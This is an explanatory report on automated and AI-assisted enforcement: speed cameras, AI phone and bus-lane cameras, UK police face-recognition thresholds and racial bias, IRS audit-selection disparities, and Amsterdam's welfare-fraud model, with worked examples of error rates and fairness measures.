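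In Chicago, Sutton and Tilahun compared crashes at 101 speed-camera locations in 2010–2012, before the cameras, with crashes there in 2015–2017. Cities tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes. Part of any unusually high count is bad luck, so the next count would probably be lower even without a camera, an effect called regression to the mean. Sutton and Tilahun corrected for it with the Empirical Bayes method, which blends a site's own record with the record of similar sites:

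expected crashes = w × typical crashes at similar sites + (1 − w) × crashes recorded at this site

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a site had 12 crashes, similar sites typically had 6, and w is 0.5. The expected number of crashes at the site is then 9. If 9 crashes happen after the camera arrives, a simple comparison shows a 25% drop, but the Empirical Bayes method shows none. Sutton and Tilahun then adjusted the expected number for changes over time, such as in traffic volume.

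The cameras prevented an estimated 36 fatal or severe-injury crashes over three years, a reduction of about 15%, and 204 injury crashes of all kinds, a reduction of 12%. The raw count of fatal and severe crashes fell by only one. Correcting for regression to the mean usually makes a camera look less effective, so the increase from 1 to 36 must come mainly from the adjustment for time. Severe crashes had become more common at similar sites without cameras, and the 15% estimate assumes that the same would have happened at the camera sites if they had not had cameras. This is plausible because the comparison sites were also in safety zones and had similar traffic, but an actual fall in severe crashes would be stronger evidence.

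Results also varied widely around the average. Together, 43 locations had 294 fewer injury crashes than expected, while 16 others had 126 more. Some of this variation is chance, but Sutton and Tilahun advised the city to examine the sites that got worse and to consider moving or switching off cameras that don't help.

### Who gains

The people a camera fines are often not the people it protects. NYC DOT found that 66% of speeders lived more than three miles from the camera that caught them, and more than 40% of the vehicles ticketed were registered outside the city. A camera prevents crashes within a few hundred feet of it, and many of the people spared are probably local residents on foot. Drivers benefit too, since 78 of the 129 people killed in an average year on Chicago's streets between 2013 and 2022 were in vehicles, by Levinson's count.

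Black Chicagoans could gain more from cameras than white Chicagoans because they die in crashes at twice the rate, according to the city's 2017 report. If crashes killed 10 of every 100,000 people in one group and 5 in another, a 15% reduction for both would save 1.5 lives per 100,000 in the first group and 0.75 in the second. But this assumes cameras cover the roads where Black residents get hurt, and Chicago has been less likely to put cameras in poor areas than in richer ones with similar crash records.

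Sutton and Tilahun's safety estimates are for places, so they don't show the race of the people who avoided a crash. But the paper includes estimates for each site, so someone could check whether sites in majority-Black areas improved as much as the others. The result would matter for the program's fairness because residents of those areas also pay the most in tickets.

Chicago mailed about 467,000 speed-camera tickets with fines in 2019. The cameras prevented about 68 injury crashes a year at the sites Sutton and Tilahun studied, or roughly one for every 7,000 tickets. The two figures don't cover exactly the same years and cameras, and the estimate leaves out crashes avoided elsewhere by drivers who slowed down.

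### The case against cameras

The Fines and Fees Justice Center, which campaigns against burdensome court and traffic debts, argued in a 2024 report that cities should treat cameras as a temporary tool. According to Streetsblog's *Is Automated Enforcement Making U.S. Cities Safer or Just Raising Revenue?*, the Center saw little evidence that fining drivers by camera improves safety or prevents violent encounters with police. The Supreme Court allows officers to use a minor violation as a pretext for a stop, so cameras do not keep them from profiling Black drivers. The Center believes cameras mainly let cities fine far more people.

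Tim Curry, the group's policy director, accepted that speed cameras reduce collisions by 20 to 37%, but said nobody had shown that the fines, rather than the cameras' presence, were responsible. Curry also argued that a ticket that arrives weeks later is a poor deterrent, while a narrower lane slows a driver at once.

In the New York study, violations dropped from the second month, so a delay in the mail evidently did not stop drivers from learning. In Vital City, the researchers argue that this pattern also counters the charge that cameras are revenue machines, because fines decline as drivers slow down. They add that the city's $50 camera tickets are lenient compared with police tickets, which can cost hundreds of dollars and carry three or more points.

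However, every New York camera issues fines, so the study can't separate the effect of the fine from the effect of knowing that a camera is there. Comparing cameras that only issue warnings with cameras that issue fines would do that. New York's low fine supports Curry's doubt that steep fines are necessary, as does the evidence from Queensland, where larger fines alone did not clearly reduce reoffending. Some drivers ignore the tickets altogether. New York's worst offenders collect hundreds, and its legislators have considered requiring speed-limiting devices in their cars.

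Curry also argued that better streets can be cheap. The federal government has estimated that a speed hump costs $1,000 to $8,000, while a New York audit found that the city spent about $4,000 per camera on maintenance. Humps suit quiet streets better than the wide, fast roads where many of the busiest cameras stand, but Curry also recommends painting lanes to look narrower. A city can use a camera until it has rebuilt the road, but it risks coming to depend on the revenue from fines, as Curry says Chicago and Washington have.

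The newer evidence does not rebut the Center's argument that cameras and pretextual stops can coexist. The New York researchers measured crashes rather than police stops, and Chicago's experience fits the argument. The restrictions in Philadelphia and St. Paul reduced minor stops directly, which no camera program has clearly done.

### Ended programs and the backlash

Governments have seldom abandoned cameras because of racial disparities alone. Texas and New Jersey cited cost, the difficulty of enforcing tickets, and doubts about whether the cameras worked, according to Sutton and Tilahun, but the most frequent reason was public opposition to programs people found opaque. In July 2021, 11 states prohibited or restricted cameras.

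Rose reported that opposition has grown as cameras have spread to more states, including to school zones across Florida. *Radar love*, an opinion piece from the Pacific Research Institute, a think tank that is critical of cameras, quotes a Georgia state representative who accused school-zone programs of existing "to write tickets and rake in revenue". The Trump administration cut federal grants for automated enforcement in February 2026, as Vital City reports, and has moved to ban traffic cameras in Washington.

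Houston voters ended the city's red-light camera program in a 2010 referendum. *Criminal Deterrence when There Are Offsetting Risks* (2020) used 12 years of police accident data to study the effect. Angle collisions, in which one car hits the side of another, rose by about 26% and all other collisions fell by 19%, according to the American Economic Association. The two changes roughly canceled out because angle collisions are less common. Red-light cameras evidently make some drivers brake hard to avoid a ticket, which creates another risk. Speed cameras don't force drivers to choose between stopping and going, so Houston is a poor guide to what Florida or Georgia would lose by removing their speed cameras.

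## What changes when AI interprets the images?

A speed camera measures speed, which is what the law limits. If a car goes 41 mph in a 30 mph zone, the city only has to decide how much speeding to tolerate. No instrument measures whether a driver is holding a phone or wearing a seat belt, so governments use AI to classify images for these offenses. The software scores each picture on how strongly it resembles the offense and flags every picture that scores above a threshold someone has set.

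When Chicago lowered its speed threshold to 6 mph over the limit, it fined many more people, but they had all been speeding. Lowering the threshold of a classifier that detects phone use also catches more offenders, but it flags innocent drivers too, because a hand holding a wallet can look a lot like a hand holding a phone. A classifier's score is also harder to contest than a speed. Drivers know what 6 mph over the limit means, but no law defines a score of 0.8, and it needn't mean an 80% chance of guilt.

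### What a small error rate does

Suppose cameras photograph a million vehicles and 1% of the drivers, or 10,000, are holding phones. The software flags 95% of those drivers (9,500) and wrongly flags 1% of the other 990,000 (9,900). It classifies about 99% of vehicles correctly, yet more than half of its flags are wrong, because drivers without phones far outnumber those with them. If only 0.1% of drivers were holding phones, there would be 950 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones.

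A higher threshold might flag 80% of offenders and 0.1% of the others. That would cut the wrong flags from 9,900 to 990 but raise the number of missed offenders from 500 to 2,000.

Suppose the million drivers fall into two equal-sized groups that use their phones equally often, but the software wrongly flags 1% of innocent drivers in group A and 2% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
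| Offenders flagged | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| All flags | 9,700 | 14,650 |
| Wrong fines, if reviewers reject 95% of wrong flags | about 250 | about 500 |

Group B gets 51% more scrutiny for the same behavior. Reviewers reduce wrong fines in both groups, but if they are equally careful with everyone, group B still gets twice as many. They can't correct unequal misses, because they never see the offenders the software misses. If the software caught 95% of group A's offenders and only 85% of group B's, group A would receive more fines for the same conduct.

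There is no obvious reason for radar to work worse for one group of drivers than another, but image software might, for example if seat belts are harder to detect against some kinds of clothing.

### Phones and seat belts in Queensland

Queensland, Australia, has used AI cameras made by Acusensus since July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the volumes for 2024.

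| Stage | Cases | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | |
| Reviewed by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by the state revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

Reviewers therefore rejected about 96% of what the AI sent them. A high rejection rate is expected when an offense is rare, and only about one assessment in 1,800 ended in a fine. That second figure is per assessment, not per vehicle, because the AI can assess the same photograph for both a phone and a seat belt. Some rejected cases may have been real offenses that the photograph didn't show clearly enough.

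A rejection rate that high would be alarming if the fines went out automatically, but it may be what the state wants. The Audit Office explains that the large number of vendor reviews lets people check more of the AI's work while its accuracy improves. The drawback is that the vendor's staff see many pictures of people who did nothing wrong, although software first crops the pictures to hide irrelevant details and protect people's identities.

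The audit's accuracy statistics count cases at each stage but do not break down errors by drivers' race, sex or age. The transport department checks every week that the AI's results agree with human assessments, but overall agreement could be high even if one group's error rate was double another's. State policy has required an ethical risk assessment of AI systems since September 2024. A year later, the department had not completed a full one for these cameras, though its earlier privacy assessments had considered discrimination. The department could have people label a random sample of all the pictures, including those the AI did not flag, and compare error rates between groups.

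Victoria, another Australian state, has a similar program but weaker records. Smy reports in *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* that the state's auditor could not determine whether the cameras had improved safety and found little evidence behind the choice of sites. Someone still has to decide where to put AI cameras, so they raise the same siting questions as speed cameras.

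### Bus lanes in New York

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) mounts AI cameras on New York City buses to catch vehicles blocking bus lanes and stops. Hayden AI supplies the system under an $83 million contract. When 1,020 buses were in the program, NBC New York reported that the cameras had issued more than 530,000 violations since 2019. The MTA has now equipped more than 1,300 buses.

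About 3,800 of the tickets were mistakes. According to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025), the MTA blamed a "programming error" by Hayden AI for about 800 of them. The other 3,000 or so went out during what should have been a 60-day warning period on newly enforced routes, so many of those vehicles may have been blocking a lane. The MTA voided the tickets and promised refunds.

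The known mistakes in New York amount to about 0.7% of the violations, close to the 0.8% of tickets found invalid in the 2014 audit of Chicago's red-light cameras. But New York's true rate could be higher, because its mistakes came to light after people complained, while Chicago's auditors searched for errors. An owner named Han contested several of the New York tickets in court with little success. The apologies came only after a local television station covered the story.

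A mistake tied to one place affects the same people repeatedly. Under the schedule on New York City's *MTA bus camera violations* page, the fine rises from $50 for a first violation to $250 for a fifth within 12 months. A car owner wrongly ticketed for parking in the same spot every day would count as a repeat offender, and five wrong tickets would cost $750. The published figures don't show which neighborhoods or groups received the wrong tickets.

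People were supposed to catch these errors. According to Jalopnik's *New York City's $83 Million AI Bus Cameras*, the city's transportation department says a person reviews every violation its automated cameras flag, more than 40,000 a day. The department would not say how many reviewers it has or how they missed hundreds of wrong tickets on two bus routes. Spending one minute on each violation would take more than 80 people working eight-hour shifts each day.

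### Faces in the police database

Face recognition is the best place to look for how AI errors vary by group, because the British government paid for tests that measured them. Police across the UK use it to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and the software lists the most similar faces. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) of the test results from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

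The National Physical Laboratory, which specializes in measurement, tested the Cognitec software in use and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It reused photographs of 401 volunteers, from acting agencies and the police cadets, that London's Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to test another company's software. The laboratory searched for the volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnicity. The database included the volunteer's photograph in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where any match above the threshold was therefore wrong.

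| Result | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person returned, threshold 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Wrong person returned, threshold 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right person returned, threshold 0.9 | 91% | 98% | 87% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women returned a wrong person 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men. The rate for white people is so low that it must come from about one wrong match, so the exact ratio between the Black and white rates is unreliable. The gap between them was still statistically significant.

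With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the suspect isn't in the database. The Home Office reports that police were using a setting that returned the right match more than 99% of the time. At a threshold of 0.9 the rate was 91.9%, so the police threshold must have been lower than 0.9.

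A wrong match harms someone in the database with a similar face, rather than the person in the submitted picture, who remains unidentified. The wrongly matched person is in the database because police once photographed them in custody, and sometimes because a force kept the photograph after it should have deleted it.

### The dispute over the threshold

According to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test results. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month. Its documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible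 match from 56% to 14%.

Wrong matches cannot account for all of that drop, because the software would then have been returning wrong people far more often than in the laboratory, even for the worst-affected group. But real security-camera pictures are much poorer than the volunteers' photographs, and poor pictures tend to lower the scores of correct matches too. The higher threshold probably made police miss many real suspects, so the forces had a reasonable complaint. The council's documents also acknowledged that the higher threshold significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that this raises the question of whether the technology is useful only to people who accept the bias.

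The laboratory's figures show how much the choice of threshold can matter. The Home Office and the council would not disclose the police settings, so 0.9 and 0.8 are only illustrations. Suppose police run 10,000 searches for white suspects and 10,000 for Black suspects, none of whom are in the database. At 0.9, the software returns no one. At 0.8, it returns wrong people in about 4 of the white searches and 550 of the Black ones. The disparity arises before any officer has judged the matches, from a single threshold applied equally to every search. Officials who set a threshold after seeing the test results know which groups will be wrongly matched more often.

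The higher threshold also affects racial groups unequally. At 0.9, the software missed 13% of Black volunteers who were in the database, 9% of white ones and 2% of Asian ones. Missed matches harm different people than wrong matches do, because a missed match leaves a crime unsolved, while a wrong one can bring an innocent person under investigation.

Police can add to the disparity through the pictures they choose to submit. The National Physical Laboratory notes that the mix of people in those pictures affects who appears among the matches. If officers search for Black suspects disproportionately often, more Black people in the database will come up as candidates, whatever the software's error rates.

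### Better software and new rules

Some of the bias came from old software. The police database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's program when 5.9 was current, and the company says its upgrades significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, November 2026) described a newly tested algorithm as "without bias" and said forces could begin using it the following year. The Home Office's earlier *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests was more careful. It said that at some settings the software was accurate and had no significant variation between groups, and that police could consider changing the national settings as a matter of operational policy. If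 forces again find that the fair setting gives them too few leads, the same argument could start again.

Live face recognition, in which cameras scan passersby for people on a watchlist, depends on its settings in the same way. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found one such system equitable at thresholds of 55 and 63 with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, but not at 50, where the worst-affected group had a false alert rate above 1 in 1,000, the limit that police guidance suggests.

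A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. At a threshold of 55, the system wrongly flagged about 1 in 5,700 passersby when the watchlist had 18,000 faces and 1 in 57,000 when it had 1,800. If 100,000 people walked past, that would be about 18 false alerts with the longer list and 2 with the shorter one.

"Equitable" here partly means that the test produced too few errors to compare. At 55, with a larger watchlist of 180,000, three volunteers set off false alerts, and none of them was white. About 58% of the volunteers were not white, so even if race had no effect on errors, all three would be non-white about one time in five. If a police force scans hundreds of thousands of people and records the errors, it will have enough of them to show whether error rates differ by race.

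Regulators have had trouble keeping up. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told it earlier about the bias in the police database. Essex Police paused live face recognition after finding possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law requiring independent bias testing and for a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. An independent body might have objected when the police chiefs lowered the threshold, but only if it had known about the change.

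### What human reviewers add

The Home Office's main answer to the bias is that software never makes the decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and police must look for other evidence before acting. It is unknown whether these checks remove the unequal errors, because the National Physical Laboratory tested the software without the operators.

Recent evidence suggests that the checks sometimes fail. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that officers had sometimes relied on possible matches without checking them enough, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. They also found that police did not always record their use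 of the system. This weakens the assurance in the police chiefs' documents that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

A wrong match can harm someone even without an arrest. Live cameras in London wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist. He told Wilding and Boffey that officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

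Reviewers do best when the photograph shows whether the AI is right. In Queensland, for example, they can look for the phone in the image. A photograph of a car in a bus lane may not show whether the lane was already being enforced that week, so a reviewer who trusted the system's settings would have approved the tickets New York mistakenly issued during a warning period. Checking a face match is harder still. The software searches millions of photographs for the closest resemblance, so even a wrong match is likely to look right.

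How often the software is wrong may also affect how carefully people check it. The vendor's staff in Queensland reject about 19 of every 20 flags, so they constantly see it make mistakes. Revenue office staff see mostly sound cases and might be quicker to agree, though two of them review each case and they still reject 17%.

None of this is a controlled measurement of how far people defer to a flag. An agency could make one by adding pictures it knows show no violation to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they approve as violations. If it varied the race of the people in those pictures, it would also learn whether its reviewers are harder on some groups. That matters more with these systems than with a speed camera in Illinois, where reviewers judge a car and its plate. A reviewer checking for a seat belt may see part of the driver's body, and one comparing faces has to look at the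 person's face, which radar does not detect.

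## What happens when AI chooses whom to investigate?

A speed camera measures every car that passes it, so once a city has installed it, nobody has to choose which drivers to check. Tax agencies and welfare offices can't check everyone, so they have to choose. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about one in 190 of the individual returns filed for 2014, and it used software to pick many of them.

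Software of this kind typically gives each case a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely the case is to involve a violation, and investigators open the cases with the highest scores. Designers choose what the score should predict, and they usually train the model on records of past investigations. Either choice can produce a racial disparity even if the model has no information about race. The records are also incomplete. For example, a tax agency usually learns that a return was wrong only if it audited that return, just as police have no record of the speeders they let pass.

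### Estimating race from names and neighborhoods

Tax forms don't ask about race, so nobody can simply count how many Black taxpayers the IRS audits. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it from about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. For each taxpayer, they calculated the probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group:

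odds of being Black = population odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighborhood ratio

Each ratio compares how common the name or neighborhood is among Black people with how common it is among everyone else. Suppose 12% of the population is Black, which gives odds of 0.12/0.88, or about 0.14. If a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people, the surname 1.5 times as common and the neighborhood five times as common, the odds rise to about 2, or a probability of 67%. The formula assumes that names and neighborhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. That isn't quite true, but the researchers got similar results using neighborhoods alone.

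They then used the probabilities to estimate audit rates by race in two ways. One method counts the taxpayer above as two-thirds of a Black taxpayer and one-third of a non-Black one, which mixes the two groups and understates the gap. The other fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability of being Black rises from 0 to 1. This overstates the gap, because people with names and neighborhoods more typical of Black Americans faced more audits whatever their own race. The researchers confirmed both errors using about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates.

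Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. At the low end, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. Results were similar for several other years between 2010 and 2018. Even the low estimate is higher than the relative rate of 2.3 for police stops in Chicago, although the Chicago rate is based on the drivers on a road and the audit rate on everyone who filed a return.

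Most of the gap comes from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers with low or moderate incomes. By the researchers' main calculation, about 70% of the gap comes from unequal audit rates among claimants. The IRS audited 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.0% of other claimants. Only about a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other people.

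An official's prejudice is unlikely to explain the gap, because about three-quarters of the audited claims came from the Dependent Database, a program that picks returns automatically and has no information about race. Differences in cheating don't explain it either. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants faced more audits at every level of underreported tax.

### What the score predicts

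To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know which returns were wrong, including those the IRS would never have picked. They used nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers the IRS had selected at random for research. They treated the credit claimants in this sample as the whole population of claimants, ranked their returns in different ways, and simulated auditing the top 1.45%, the share of claimants the IRS actually audited.

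| How returns are ranked | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted underreported tax of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True underreported tax of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The racial disparity reverses when the model's goal changes. A model that ranks returns by wrongly claimed credits selects Black claimants much more often than other claimants, with results very similar to the IRS's. A model that ranks the same people by all the tax they failed to report selects Black claimants much less often than others.

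Pursuing each goal turns up different errors. To claim a child for the credit, a taxpayer must have a qualifying relationship with the child and live with them for more than half the year. About 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16% of others. The researchers did not study why, but they suggest that lower marriage rates may contribute, since someone who helps raise an unmarried partner's child may not be allowed to claim that child. But people who hid enough business income to appear poor enough for the credit accounted for the largest sums, and they were disproportionately not Black.

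Most of the bias therefore came from the earlier decision to pursue overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax. The closest match in camera enforcement is the choice of which crashes to count when ranking sites. Judging by Farrell's and Rodrigue's figures for Washington, a city may put its cameras in different neighborhoods if it ranks sites by all crashes rather than by serious injuries.

Poor data made the disparity worse. In the table, the gap between Black and other claimants is 1.1 percentage points when the ranking uses true overclaims and 1.75 points when it uses predicted ones. One possible reason is that the IRS checks relationships against birth records, which lacked information about the father for 54% of the children claimed by Black taxpayers and 37% of those claimed by others. Black fathers entitled to the credit may therefore look suspicious more often. Incomplete records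 have the opposite effect with speed cameras, because the owner gets no ticket when Chicago can't match a license plate to an address.

Designers must also choose whether to predict that a return contains any error or how much money is missing. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the IRS's audit model has historically predicted whether a taxpayer misreported. In the abstract of an earlier draft of their paper, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) listed trying to minimize the "no-change rate", the share of audits that find nothing to correct, among the policies that raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers. Their final analysis had mixed results. When the models predicted whether a return was wrong by at least $100, instead of the amount, the audit rate of Black taxpayers rose relative to that of others if all errors counted, but fell if only errors in credits did.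 Since the IRS concentrates on credits, this choice doesn't seem to explain the racial disparity in its audits.

The IRS has reasons to focus on credits. About a quarter of the money paid out through the Earned Income Tax Credit exceeds what the recipients are entitled to. Auditing a credit by mail also costs only about $23 per return, compared with $370 for a return with substantial business income. Switching to a model that predicts all unpaid tax would raise the cost of auditing claimants nearly tenfold, but the additional tax found would far exceed the additional cost. Returns picked by that model had underreported an average of $10,164, compared with $5,952 for returns picked by predicted credit errors.

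These are simulations, and IRS policy kept the researchers from publishing details of the real selection process. An agency might also have aims other than revenue, such as avoiding audits of honest people or deterring a particular kind of fraud. Still, Congress doesn't require the IRS to put credits ahead of other unpaid tax, so the agency could have chosen differently.

### What the tax agency did next

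The IRS (2023) accepted the finding in a September letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee and said its own research had confirmed the general result. It had already changed how its risk scores use information about where children live. It promised to substantially cut mail audits of credits, try two new ways of selecting cases, and publish the results.

TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report from the inspector general who oversees the IRS, found that the agency had cut these audits significantly. A new scoring model had largely replaced the old one. One pilot, begun in August 2024, uses machine learning to find doubtful business expenses on returns that claim credits, an approach that follows directly from the research. The other, begun in fiscal year 2025, tests a machine-learning model against the Dependent Database,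 with results expected after about a year. But the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial disparity, so it could not tell whether it had succeeded. It agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

The IRS still faces pressure to audit poor claimants. In a letter published by the Treasury, the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024) wrote that reports of improper payments had led Congress and federal watchdogs to push the IRS for more audits of people who claim the credit. If so, that pressure should now be greater. According to *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026), the share of refundable credits paid improperly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion.

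The IRS also lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025 (Williamson and Chen, 2026, *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*), and its audits collected $3.5 billion less that fiscal year (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*). An agency short of trained examiners will find mail audits more attractive than business audits that cost 16 times as much. In September 2026, *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers and that middle-income earners were the least likely to be audited. That month, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. Elzayn and colleagues' estimates stop at tax year 2018, so they can't show whether the new scoring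 model has narrowed the racial gap.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The IRS discovered its disparity after using its system for many years, while Amsterdam tried to prevent one from the start. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful because its national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk profiles. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

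When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

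*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom to which the city gave the model's code. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. Anyone who scored above 0.56 was referred to an investigator.

The city had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model.

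| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes.

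The measures conflict because a larger share of non-Dutch applications were judged to need investigation, about 60% compared with 47% of Dutch ones in these data. Suppose a model caught 60% of the applications that needed investigation and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest, for both groups. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 360 correctly and 120 wrongly. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would flag 282 correctly and 159 wrongly. Although those two rates are the same for both groups, 25% of the non-Dutch flags and 36% of the Dutch flags would be wrong.

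Amsterdam chose the second measure in the table, so that each group would bear an equal share of needless investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies seldom do, and found that they, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

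To correct the model, the city changed how much each old case counted in training. Among past cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases that had not needed investigation. The retrained model linked the circumstances of non-Western applicants less strongly with errors, and the gap by nationality almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and the one between parents and people without children grew.

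In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and a new bias appeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

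It isn't clear why the bias reversed. Chance may have played a part, because 1,600 applications is a small number for comparing groups. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, for example, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the gap would be about 22%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced them, in which case the city could compare the model only with their earlier performance.

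The excess of flags is easier to explain, because the city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations in which investigators had labeled more than half of the people as worth investigating. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. A model trained on these records will give too many people high scores, so a cutoff of 0.56 was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff would have fixed the number of flags but not necessarily the bias.

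Two upstream choices caused problems in Amsterdam, the cutoff and the use of past investigations as training data. The cutoff is like a speed camera's threshold, except that 6 mph over the limit means the same for every driver. The training data have no real counterpart, because speed cameras don't learn from old tickets. The closest is the small part police judgment plays in Chicago's ranking of camera sites, but an installed camera measures everyone's speed the same way, whereas in Amsterdam old judgments about people could affect each new applicant's score.

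Some critics objected to the project regardless of its results. An advisory council that included welfare recipients asked the city to stop in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate to score every applicant when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council had long considered the old process discriminatory too. When the pilot ended, applicants went back to being assessed by caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected.

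### When the checks create the evidence

Amsterdam trained its model once, on old investigations. If an agency keeps adding the results of its own checks to the training data, an early imbalance can sustain itself. The standard example of this feedback loop is place-based predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen and police patrol there.

Suppose 10% of the people police check in each of two areas have committed an offense. Police happen to make 60 of their 100 checks in Northside and 40 in Southside, so they record six offenses in Northside and four in Southside. Software that assigns checks in proportion to recorded offenses will recommend the same split again. After ten rounds, the records show 60 offenses in Northside and 40 in Southside. The split now looks much better supported, though police have learned nothing new about where offenses happen.

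A more aggressive rule makes things worse. If after each round police move ten checks to the area with more recorded offenses, Northside gets 70 checks, then 80, then 90, and after four rounds all 100. Southside then no longer appears in new records.

Dividing the offenses found by the number of checks solves the problem, because 6/60 and 4/40 are both 10%. But this works only if police record the checks that find nothing and keep making some checks in every area. The IRS's random research audits provide this kind of data for taxes, and Elzayn and colleagues could not have tested other goals for choosing whom to audit without them.

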